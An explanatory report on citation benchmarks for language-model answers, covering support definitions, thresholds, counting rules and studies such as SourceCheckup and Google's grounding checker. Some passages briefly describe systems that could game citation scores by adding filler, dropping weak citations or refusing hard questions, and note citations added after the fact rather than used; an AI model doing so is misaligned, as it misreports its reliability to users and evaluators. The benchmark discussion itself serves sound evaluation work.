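# Benchmarks for citations in language model answers: measuring the share that pass a confidence threshold

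## What does a benchmark for citations measure?

A citation benchmark tests how well the sources that a language model cites support its answers. Language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to generate more of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. Many of these chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that users take the links as evidence that an answer rests on real sources and rarely open them. The people who build a benchmark put the same questions to one or more systems, compare each cited page with the text that cites it, either themselves or with a program, and reduce the results to a number. One such number, which is easy to state but harder to define precisely, is the share of answers whose citations pass some level of confidence.

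### One citation, four questions

Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25 and links to a paragraph from Wikipedia. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and defines what it means for a source to support generated text. "Harrison was 25" is a *claim*, a statement in an answer that a reader can check against a source. (Some benchmarks treat each sentence as one claim; others split sentences further.) The link is a *citation*, a pointer from the claim to a source, which could also be a numbered reference. *Attribution* means linking what a model writes to sources that support it. The *checker* is the person or other model that judges whether a source supports a claim.

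A checker could ask whether the Harrison link opens an existing page, whether the page is on topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. The Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, which makes him 25 at its release, so the link passes all four checks. Some real citations fail at each of these points, and passing one check is weak evidence of passing the next.

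Some cited sources do not exist. A machine-written report in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research, relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation" that matched no valid statute, regulation or judicial interpretation. A dead web link does not prove that a source was made up, because real pages disappear too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive held a copy and hallucinated if it did not. Across ten systems, 5 to 18% of links did not open, and 3 to 13% were classed as hallucinated. The hallucinated links can include real pages that vanished before the archive saved them.

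Some cited sources exist but have nothing to do with the claim. In an example from *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions (Jeong, 2026), a model answered a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines with an efficacy of about 91% and the identifier of a medical paper. The identifier was real, but it belonged to a study in eye medicine that never mentions a vaccine. Of the 4,863 citations in Jeong's audit, only 0.7% led nowhere. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim when one model checked them, and 10.6% when another did.

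Commonly, a cited page opens and concerns the right subject but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored the citations of 14 models separately for whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the facts in the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48%. Across the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time and relevance stayed above 80%, while support ranged from 39% to 77%. The paper calls the support score "Fact Check", which is a little misleading because the score compares the claim with the cited page and does not test whether the page is right.

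A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong, as the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed. He published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating, cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place, and put himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records the episode in February 2026. Gizmodo found that Google's AI answers had stopped repeating the claim and that ChatGPT's seemed to have stopped as well. An answer that gave the ranking and linked to Germain's article would cite a page that exists, is on the topic and fully supports the claim,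 even though the claim is false.

A cited source can support a false claim, as in the hot dog hoax, or fail to support a true one. The vaccine figure was roughly right, but its source gave it no support at all. By design, a benchmark that measures support will pass the hot dog claim and fail the vaccine figure.

### The "according to the source" test

Most citation benchmarks are meant to measure support, so its definition matters more than the others. Rashkin and colleagues define a source as supporting a claim if a reader of the source could correctly put "according to this source" in front of the claim. For example, one paragraph supports the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out, even though it never gives his age and the reader has to subtract one date from another to work it out.

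The test therefore allows some inference, and people will disagree about how much. In another of the paper's examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a checker also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions.

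The test is strict in other respects. A claim must first make sense on its own or in its conversation. Raters can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was 25, so Rashkin and colleagues had raters confirm that they understood a piece of text before showing them the source. They found that raters who saw the source immediately were too forgiving of unclear writing. The source must also support everything in the text. Raters answer no if it supports only half of a sentence, or if the wording omits context that changes the meaning.

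Not every benchmark is this strict, and some use the word "citation" for an easier test. One layer of the scheme in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) passes any claim that cites an existing, on-topic document, even if the claim goes well beyond it. A later layer checks for overstatement. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which covers citations in scientific papers, uses six grades instead of yes and no. "Peripheral" is a major error, in which the cited paper deals with a related topic but never states the claim. "Partially supported" is a minor error, in which the claim has some basis in the paper but overstates it. A yes-or-no benchmark has to count partially supported claims as either passes or failures, and its headline figure depends on that choice.

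Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left both truth and the quality of the source out of the definition. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Attributed Question Answering*. For all but the simplest questions, it is very hard to judge whether a claim is factual, but a checker who has the source can usually tell whether the claim is in it. The reader then decides whether to trust the source. This is reasonable as long as readers do some of the checking, but Germain complains that people no longer click.

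Under the formal definition, the hearer must affirm the "according to" sentence "with a chosen level of confidence". Rashkin and colleagues never set that level. They asked five raters a yes-or-no question and took the majority. But their definition already implied that support comes in degrees and that somebody has to choose the threshold.

### Three ways to get a citation

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, distinguish three ways to produce an answer with citations. The model can write the references itself as it answers, without searching. It can retrieve passages first and then answer from them. Or the system can write the answer first and then search for sources, sometimes revising the answer to match what it finds. Newer designs fit these categories less neatly, for instance because they let the model decide mid-answer to search again.

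Each way of producing citations has a typical failure. References that a model writes unaided may not exist. In one early test that Li and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's answers were at least partly correct about half the time, but 14% of the references it suggested existed. A model that retrieves passages may answer from what it learned in training and attach a passage it didn't use. A search for sources after the answer is written may find a page that shares the answer's wording but not its substance.

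The same test applies to all three designs because "according to this source" concerns only the claim and the source, not how the system produced the link. Bohnet and colleagues used this test to compare the designs. Human raters found the answer fully supported in 65.5% of cases when the system retrieved passages first, 55.6% when it searched after answering, and 46.0% when the model produced the web address itself. The systems also differed in their models and training, so the gaps can't be attributed to the citing method alone.

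A citation can support a claim without having played any part in producing it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes work by Wallat and colleagues, who distinguish correctness, whether a citation supports the claim, from faithfulness, whether the model actually used the cited source to produce it. In a controlled test of a single open model with deliberately altered documents, they found that up to 57% of citations were rationalisations after the fact, though the figure may not carry over to commercial systems. The distinction makes no difference to a reader who wants to verify the claim, but someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer will learn little from a support score.

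### The parts of a benchmark

The study by Bohnet and colleagues is also a convenient specimen of a whole benchmark, since every part of it is simple. The questions were short factual ones that people had typed into Google. The systems were different combinations of search tools and language models. The sources were the paragraphs of Wikipedia as it stood on 13 October 2021, so that every system drew on the same text and nothing changed between tests. The checkers were five trained raters for each answer. And the summary number was the share of questions on which most of the raters found the answer fully supported:

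$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $h_i$ is 1 if the majority accepted the answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Human raters are expensive, so Bohnet and colleagues also tried an automatic checker, a language model that read the question, the answer and the cited paragraph and gave a score between 0 and 1 for how well the paragraph supported the answer. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a pass. The resulting figure is very nearly the subject of this report, the share of answers with citations above a confidence threshold, although they did not present it that way. Across whole systems, the automatic shares correlated closely with the human ones (0.96), but agreement on individual questions was much weaker.

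Almost any of these parts can be harder to keep fixed. The Wikipedia snapshot gave each answer exactly one source, which was always available. Seo and colleagues worked with the live web, where ten systems cited 396,670 different pages, and the researchers' software could retrieve only 58.3% of them. Forums were especially likely to block it. The pass rate in such a study therefore covers only the citations that could be checked.

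### From quoted evidence to research agents

The first language models that cited sources for their answers appeared in 2021 and 2022. WebGPT browsed the web through Bing and collected references so that human evaluators could check its answers, and GopherCite backed its answers with quoted evidence. By 2023 the public was using search engines with built-in chatbots. Li and colleagues report that an early audit of four of these search engines found that the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of what the engines generated.

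Research grew quickly after that, but not in an orderly way. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber counted four relevant papers from 2022, 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024 in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their search ended in February 2025, so the count excludes later papers. Three quarters of the survey's 134 papers refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with plenty of overlap. The papers use 300 different measures, which the survey sorts into seven dimensions, including attribution, citation, correctness and retrieval, and only two benchmarks recur often.

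Studies can use the same name for different measures. In 33 of the surveyed studies, "citation precision" means that a model judged whether the cited text supports the statement, an approach that comes from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. In six others, it means that the citations matched a prepared list of correct sources. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by citing a page that supports the statement but isn't on the list.

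Language model answers have also grown longer. Research agents, which run many searches and write a report on the results, can draw on hundreds of web pages. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 113 links per question from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, against 3 to 24 for ordinary models with search. Experienced raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds to judge one conversational answer against one source. At that pace, one rater would need more than two hours to check a report with 113 links, and good practice calls for several raters. Language models therefore now do most of the checking. Many of them can give a score where a person would give a yes or a no, so a threshold is needed to decide which scores count as a pass.

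With longer answers, the score also depends on whether a benchmark counts responses or individual statements, a problem Bohnet and colleagues did not face with one citation per answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) recounts a study in which Wu and colleagues found that 50 to 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For one of the stronger set-ups, GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements lacked full support. Counting responses gives a harsher result because a response fails if any part of it does.

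Suppose a company reports that 80% of its system's answers have citations above a confidence of 0.9. To interpret that figure, we need to know at least how the company decided that an answer passed, which answers it counted, and how accurate its confidence scores are. An answer might pass when its best citation reaches the threshold, or only when all of them do. The company may have left answers with no citations out of the total. And citations that its checker scores at 0.9 may turn out to be right nine times in ten, or only six.

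## How is the share of answers with confident citations defined?

The share of answers with confident citations depends on how well the cited sources must support a claim and how many of an answer's claims must meet that standard. No established benchmark seems to publish exactly this share as its main result, but existing benchmarks and one commercial service provide the parts of a definition.

### From support scores to a share

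Suppose a system gives $n$ answers, and answer $i$ contains $m_i$ claims that need a source. For claim $j$ of answer $i$, the checker reads the claim and the sources cited for it and returns a support score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely it is that the sources support the claim. A claim without a citation scores 0. The claim passes if its score reaches the threshold τ:

$$p_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{ij} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

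A counting rule then turns the passes and failures within an answer into a verdict $a_i$ on the whole answer, again 1 or 0. Three rules are in question:

- At least one claim passes: $a_i = \max_j p_{ij}$
- Every claim passes: $a_i = \min_j p_{ij}$
- At least a set fraction φ of the claims passes: $a_i = 1$ if $\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j p_{ij} \ge \varphi$

Under each of them, the passing share is the average verdict:

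$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

A fourth rule ignores the boundaries between answers and pools all the claims:

$$P_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The pooled figure is a share of claims, so a company that quotes it as a share of answers misstates what was measured. It also gives long answers more weight. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports both a pooled figure and an average across answers for two systems that answered 13 questions about a small set of research papers. One used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answering from passages it had looked up, and the other cited a wiki that a language model had compiled from the papers. When claims were pooled, the sources supported 53.8% of the RAG system's cited claims and 41.5% of the wiki system's. When each answer had equal weight, the figures were 51.1% and 37.9%.

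A benchmark must also specify which citations belong to which claim and how much of each source the checker reads. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 222 clinical questions to 14 models and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote from a medical guideline. A citation counted only for the claim just before it. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, so only half of its claims had one. When the checker saw the quotes without the surrounding guideline text, it found full support for 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when the checker could look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read. The wiki comparison first gave the wrong result because a scoring script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. The wiki led by 40.2% to 18.9% with the shortened passages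 but fell behind with the full ones.

When a claim cites several sources, the checker can read them together, or score each one separately and keep the highest score. If one page gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date of his album, the two together support a claim about his age at the album's release, but neither does alone. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) describes the same problem within a single document. Some checkers can read only a short text at once, so they split a long document into chunks and keep the best result. A claim that draws on distant parts of the document may then fail. Reading the sources together fits the "according to this source" test better, but it lets a claim pass with one good source and four irrelevant ones. Citation precision, the share of citations that help support their statement, is meant to detect these irrelevant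 citations.

### One system under four rules

Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. The four rules then give the following figures, with the set fraction at 80%:

| Claims per answer | At least one passes | Every claim passes | At least 80% pass | Claims pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 35% | 93% | 90% |
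| 30 | nearly 100% | 4% | 97% | 90% |

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, a ten-claim answer has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of passing under a rule that requires every claim to pass. If only one claim has to pass, practically every ten-claim answer passes, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The two rules give the same result for answers with a single claim.

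Under the every-claim rule, a system that writes more gets a lower score for the same reliability per claim. For 90% of ten-claim answers to pass, about 99% of the claims must pass. A doctor or a lawyer may want this strictness, since one unsupported sentence can cause harm, but it makes terse and wordy systems hard to compare without the number of claims per answer. The set-fraction rule is less strict on long answers, but if the required fraction is 80%, an answer with four claims or fewer still fails when any claim fails.

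Real claims do not fail independently, so the share of fully supported answers cannot be calculated from the pooled share of claims that pass. If every answer has ten claims and 90% of all claims pass, the share of answers that pass the every-claim rule could be anywhere from 0%, with one failure in each answer, to 90%, with all the failures in a tenth of the answers.

Under the every-claim rule, the threshold sets a minimum confidence for each claim, but confidence that all the claims have support can be much lower. Suppose an answer has ten claims that each score exactly 0.9, and the scores are accurate, so that nine in ten such claims have support. The answer passes at a threshold of 0.9, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all ten have support is only about 35%.

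Mistakes by the checker add up in a similar way. Godbole and Jia tested five automatic checkers, using a score of 0.5 as the threshold for each claim and passing a response only if every claim in it passed. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points.

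### Statements and responses in SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, measured both units on the same answers with an automated test called SourceCheckup. They collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and they put the 1,200 questions to five systems. GPT-4 then split the answers into medical statements. For example, a sentence giving a disease's rate for men and for women became two statements.

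The researchers found it hard to tell which source a system meant for which statement, so GPT-4 checked every statement against every source in the same response. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it, and a response counted as supported if all of its statements were. GPT-4 answered yes or no and gave no score, so there was no threshold.

| System | Statements per response | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
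|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 6.18 | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 4.22 | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude v2.1 | 3.84 | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.29 | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.58 | 14.3% | 7.6% |

These figures come from the February 2024 preprint, and the models are long out of date, but they show how easily the units can be confused. A writer who reports that half of the claims from GPT-4 with web search had no support has applied the number from the responses column to individual statements.

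If the statements had passed independently, only about 10% of the search system's responses would have been fully supported (0.694 to the power of 6.18). The actual figure was more than five times as high, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain responses. Missing sources explain much of this. About 17% of the responses had no source at all, 5% had only a link to a Bing search, and in another 2% the web interface failed to show the source. (A caption in the paper describes these as percentages of 1,193 "unsupported responses", but 1,193 is the number of all valid responses.) If none of the statements in those 24% were supported, and those responses had as many statements on average as the others, then about 91% of the statements in the remaining responses were supported, and about 71% of the remaining responses were fully supported. Independence would predict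 57%, which is much closer to the actual share than the prediction for all responses was.

Question difficulty probably accounts for some of the rest. Close to 80% of the search system's responses to Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with around 30% for Reddit questions, which are more open-ended and often need several sources.

GPT-4 was a reasonable checker for this task. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 of the search system's statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed that 105 of them were. The rule for matching sources to statements is more debatable. It is generous in counting a statement as supported if any source in the response supports it, but strict in not letting two sources support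 a statement jointly.

### Google's Check Grounding service

SourceCheckup has counting rules but no threshold. Among tools in everyday use, a checker that Google Cloud sells to developers comes closest to the full definition. It is part of Agent Search, which Google Cloud renamed from Vertex AI Search in April 2026, according to its *Agent Search release notes*. A developer sends the service an answer and up to 200 reference passages, which Google calls "facts" whether or not they are true. The service is meant to reply in under half a second, so that a chatbot can check each answer before showing it.

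Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the guide to its grounding-check service, treats each sentence as one claim. A claim counts as supported only if the passages support all of it. For example, "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because of the date, even though the names are right. Sentences such as "Here is what I found" are exempt because they state no fact. For other sentences, the service cites a passage if it reaches the citation threshold, which is 0.6 unless the developer changes it.

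On request, the service also returns a number from 0 to 1 for each claim. This number corresponds most closely to $s_{ij}$. Google Cloud's technical reference, *Method*, calls it a "confidence score". The guide calls it a support score, but also uses that term for a whole-answer score that "loosely approximates the fraction of claims" that the passages support.

The guide illustrates this with two passages about the film *Titanic*. One, from Simple Wikipedia, names James Cameron as director and Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as stars, and gives the release date as 19 December 1997. The other, labelled Rotten Tomatoes, describes the ship and its sinking in 1912. One sample answer reads "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence gets a citation, but the second doesn't because Brad Pitt was not in the film. The whole answer scores 0.54,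 about what it should with one of its two sentences supported. It would pass if only one claim had to pass, but not if every claim did.

The threshold of 0.6 applies to the link between a sentence and a passage, so an overall score of 0.54 doesn't mean that the answer narrowly failed. A developer who shows only answers with an overall score of 0.9 or more is in effect applying a set-fraction rule. An answer with twenty sentences, one of them invented, could score about 0.95 and be shown.

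The score also depends on how a system splits its answer into sentences. If the sample answer ended "It starred Kate Winslet. It starred Brad Pitt.", two of its three sentences would have support instead of one of two, with the same content. If the whole answer were one sentence, that sentence would lack support. With an accurate checker, the every-claim rule fails all three versions, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparing systems with different writing styles.

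Another sample answer in the guide appears to cite the wrong passage. It reads "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997", with the citation [1] on the second sentence. The service numbers the cited passages from 0, so [1] is the Rotten Tomatoes passage, which mentions 1912 but not 1997. The Wikipedia passage gives 1997 twice. The answer still scores 0.99. This may be an error in the guide and not real output from the service, but it shows that a benchmark can measure either whether the supplied passages support a claim or whether the cited passage does. Under the definition above, the claim about the release year fails because the cited passage doesn't support it.

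Google gives no credit for partial support, which matters a great deal in practice. Zhang and colleagues sorted claims into fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. The quotes gave at least partial support to 98.3% of GPT-5.4's claims and 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's, but full support to only 75.6% and 37.1%, respectively. In one typical case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week.

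This choice remains even when the checker returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 might mean that support for the claim is uncertain, or that the source clearly supports only a little over half of the claim. Since $s_{ij}$ is the probability of full support, the aspirin claim should score close to 0. A benchmark that gives credit for partial support should report it separately.

### Missing citations, missing claims and refusals

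A chatbot that uses Google's service can drop every citation that scores below 0.6, so that all the remaining citations pass a threshold of 0.6, however poor the answers are. Counting claims that have no citation as failures solves this problem. Bohnet and colleagues avoided a similar circularity by reporting only human ratings for systems whose citations the automatic checker had helped to choose.

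*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on AI output that displays its evidence, takes this approach for claims. Its main measure divides the number of fully supported claims by the number of all claims evaluated, including those with no evidence attached and those whose evidence won't open. A second measure divides by only the claims whose evidence a checker could assess, and the paper always reports it together with the share of claims that it covers. The two are linked:

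$$\frac{\text{supported}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{\text{supported}}{\text{assessable}} \times \frac{\text{assessable}}{\text{all claims}}$$

If no evidence can be assessed, the second measure is "not estimable", which is different from zero.

In the wiki comparison, 88.0% of the RAG system's claims and 76.3% of the wiki system's carried a citation. Counting all claims instead of only cited ones therefore lowers the supported share from 53.8% to about 47% for the RAG system and from 41.5% to about 32% for the wiki system. It can also change a ranking. Among claims with a genuine quote attached, Zhang and colleagues found full support for 44.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's. Among all claims, the figures were 24.9% and 37.1%, because many of Haiku's claims had no valid quote.

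An answer that makes claims but cites nothing should fail under any of the counting rules, as it did in SourceCheckup. A claim whose source the checker can't open should also count as not passing in the main figure. This penalizes a system that cites a sound page behind a paywall, so the benchmark should report the number of claims with unopenable sources alongside the result.

The rules give different results for an answer with no claims that need a source. The every-claim rule passes it because there is no claim to fail, the at-least-one rule fails it, and the set-fraction rule is undefined because it divides zero by zero. If the question called for no facts, for instance because the user only said thank you, it is sensible to leave the answer out of $n$ and report how many were left out. Answers without claims can be common. Wu and colleagues called a response valid if it contained at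 least one medical statement. GPT-4 with web search gave 1,193 valid responses to the 1,200 questions, but Gemini Pro gave only 1,029, so the treatment of empty responses affects about one in seven of its answers.

Refusals contain no claims, but leaving them out would let a system raise its share by declining every hard question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, guards against this in a test where models answer from a supplied document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, and a response that evades the request counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is supported. Refusals should likewise count as failures in the passing share when the available sources contain an answer. When the sources contain no answer, refusing is correct, and those questions need a separate count.

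Suppose a system receives 100 questions, all of which its sources can answer. It refuses 20, and 60 of its 80 answers pass. Its passing share is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The developer may add that 75% of the system's answers passed, as long as the developer also reports the coverage of 80% next to that figure.

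## How often do answers cite anything, and which statements should?

A citation rate is the share of answers, or of claims that need a source, that carry any citation, whether or not the source supports them. It is easier to measure than support because nobody has to read the sources. It also sets an upper limit on the support figures. If a system cites 60% of its claims, at most 60% of all its claims can pass at any threshold.

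The citation rate depends on which citations belong to which statements, which statements need a citation, and which answers go into the total. Different but reasonable choices can give the same paragraph a rate of 50% or 100%.

### Finding citations and attaching them to statements

A program finds citations by searching the text for web links, footnotes and bracketed numbers, and matching each number to an entry in the list of sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a working paper by Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports numbers with no matching source in answers from Google's Gemini and, less often, from Perplexity's Sonar. A program that looked only for brackets would count these numbers as citations.

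Strauss and colleagues also excluded links to pages that did not appear in the system's own search log. These links made up 7% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Excluding them makes sense for a study of how systems credit the pages they read, but a reader would still see the links, and they might work. To avoid counting a page twice, the researchers removed the parameters at the end of each web address, where sites often put tracking codes. Some sites also use these parameters to identify an article or forum thread, so removing them can count different pages as one.

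Next, each citation needs a statement. Suppose an answer consists of these four sentences:

1. George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943.
2. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. (Link to page A)
3. He was therefore 25 at the time.
4. The album was the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*. (Link to page B)

If a citation covers only its own sentence, two of the four sentences are cited, and the citation rate is 50%. If it also covers the uncited sentences before it, the citation to page A covers the first two sentences and the citation to page B covers the last two, so the rate is 100%.

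In their study of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues treat these two rules as versions of a single rule, in which a citation covers up to *k* claims just before it and none from before the previous citation. Their main results set *k* to 1, which gives the narrow rule. A large *k* gives the wider rule.

Both rules can misjudge which claims a citation covers. The narrow rule counts Harrison's date of birth as uncited even if page A is a biography that gives both dates. People often put one reference at the end of a passage that relies on it, and a model that has learned from their writing may do the same. The wide rule attaches page B to Harrison's age, which a page about the film may never mention. It also counts every claim in a ten-sentence paragraph as cited if there is a single link at the end. Switching a benchmark to the wide rule can therefore raise the citation rate and lower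 the share of cited claims that are supported, even though the answers are the same.

The narrow rule is fair if the system was told to cite every claim, as in the clinical study. For other text, it is better to match citations to sentences by meaning. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined research agents in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* The agents' reports often leave sentences without a citation of their own, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to work out which citations belonged to each sentence. This method handles more styles of writing, but it adds a second automatic judge, with its own mistakes, before anyone has checked a source.

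When a sentence has several citations, a benchmark that splits sentences into separate facts has to decide which citations belong to which fact. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) examined 600 sentences and found several citations in only 14.8% of them. In 71 of those, or about four fifths, all the citations were grouped at the end. Human annotators applied the whole group to every fact in the sentence in all 71 cases, which is a good reason for a program to do the same. A citation in the middle of a sentence should go only to the fact next to it.

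### Which statements need a source?

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that tests answers to questions about long documents. When a statement has no citation, GPT-4o uses the question and the full answer to judge whether it is a factual statement based on the document. A "functional sentence", which organizes an answer without adding facts, needs no citation; an example is "The proposed method has the following advantages:". Introductions, transitions, summaries, and reasoning or inference from earlier parts of the answer are exempt.

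*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to train a research agent. Its prompt requires a citation for any sentence that introduces a concrete factual claim, an empirical result, a detail of a dataset or model, a number, a comparison or an attribution. A sentence needs no citation if it only introduces a topic, makes a transition, restates the question or summarizes claims already cited. The agent must also enclose the supported text in a tag that names the source, and everything outside the tags counts as uncited.

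The two tests can disagree about the third sentence in the Harrison example. "He was therefore 25 at the time" is an inference from the two sentences before it, so it is exempt under the LongCite test. Under the DeepRubric prompt it probably needs a citation, because it contains a number and does not fit any of the listed exemptions. (The paper's own description of the test does exempt reasoning steps, but the prompt leaves them out.)

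A benchmark can leave exempt sentences out of the count or, as LongCite and DeepRubric do, give them full marks even when they have no citation. With the narrow attachment rule, the Harrison answer scores 67% by the first method, because two of its three counted sentences have citations, and 75% by the second. The difference grows with the amount of filler. An answer with five factual sentences, five functional ones and no citations would get 50% for citation recall under the LongCite rule and 0% if the functional sentences were left out. Leaving them out is better for a benchmark, and even more so for a training reward, because a model could otherwise raise its citation score by writing more transitions.

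Sentences exempt from citation can make up a large part of an answer. In the clinical study, a model first picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. It kept 568 of GPT-5 mini's 574 sentences but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792. Haiku gave citations for 74.8% of those claims, but the cited claims made up only 33% of all its sentences.

The available figures don't directly measure how well people agree on which statements need a source. Hirsch and colleagues had two people sort each of 50 sentences from one research agent into six categories, one of which was "no citation needed". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The automatic method chose the same category as the final human verdict for 76% of the sentences. Both figures cover all six categories together, including judgments of whether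 the sentence was faithful to its inputs.

Annotators for *CiteEval* (2025), another citation benchmark, agreed almost perfectly on context attribution, in which they trace each statement to its context before rating any citations (0.980 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha). They agreed less on the ratings themselves (0.774). The first result is encouraging, but deciding whether a reader would want a source for a statement is a slightly different task. For LongCite, people and GPT-4o gave the same citation recall score to 75.0% of statements, but that score reflects both whether a statement needs a citation and whether its citations support it.

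Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Eleven language models then made the same choices. DeepSeek's model matched the human choice most often, in 62.7% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. People particularly wanted citations for medical statements, and the models matched their choices relatively well on those.

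Humans chose a sentence containing a number 61.9% of the time, while the models did so between 48.0% (Mistral Small) and 61.6% (GPT-5) of the time. Every model also chose sentences with people's names less often than humans did. But most models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often, which Ando and Harada attribute to the models' training data. If a model with the same biases decides which statements are exempt from citation, it may excuse uncited numbers and names, which readers often want to check.

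But only one person judged each pair, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would agree. If they would agree only 65% of the time, a model at 62.7% is doing about as well as it can. Choosing which of two sentences needs a source more is also easier than deciding whether a single sentence needs one. Until someone measures how often people agree on that decision, a benchmark should publish the prompt it uses to exempt sentences and report the citation rate with and without exemptions.

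### Which answers belong in the total?

The share of answers that cite anything can be calculated over all answers, only those for which the system searched the web, or only those with checkable claims. The study by Strauss and colleagues, the broadest discussed here, shows how much this choice matters. It covers 13,929 answers to about 7,000 questions that people asked in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a website where users compare AI systems. Each question was answered by two of eleven systems, which included four versions of GPT-4o, five of Sonar and two of Gemini, all with web search available.

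The researchers recorded which pages appeared in each system's search log and which of them the answer cited. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| System | Answers | No search in the log | No citation, all answers | No citation, answers that searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,272 | 24% | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini | 2,394 | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Sonar | 6,263 | 2% | 11% | 9% |
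| All | 13,929 | 16% | 30% | 17% |

GPT-4o and Gemini left answers uncited for different reasons. Nearly all of GPT-4o's uncited answers came without a recorded search. Gemini searched for two thirds of its answers and still gave no usable link in most of them. A developer would fix GPT-4o's problem by making it search more often and Gemini's by making it show its sources, so both columns are worth reporting.

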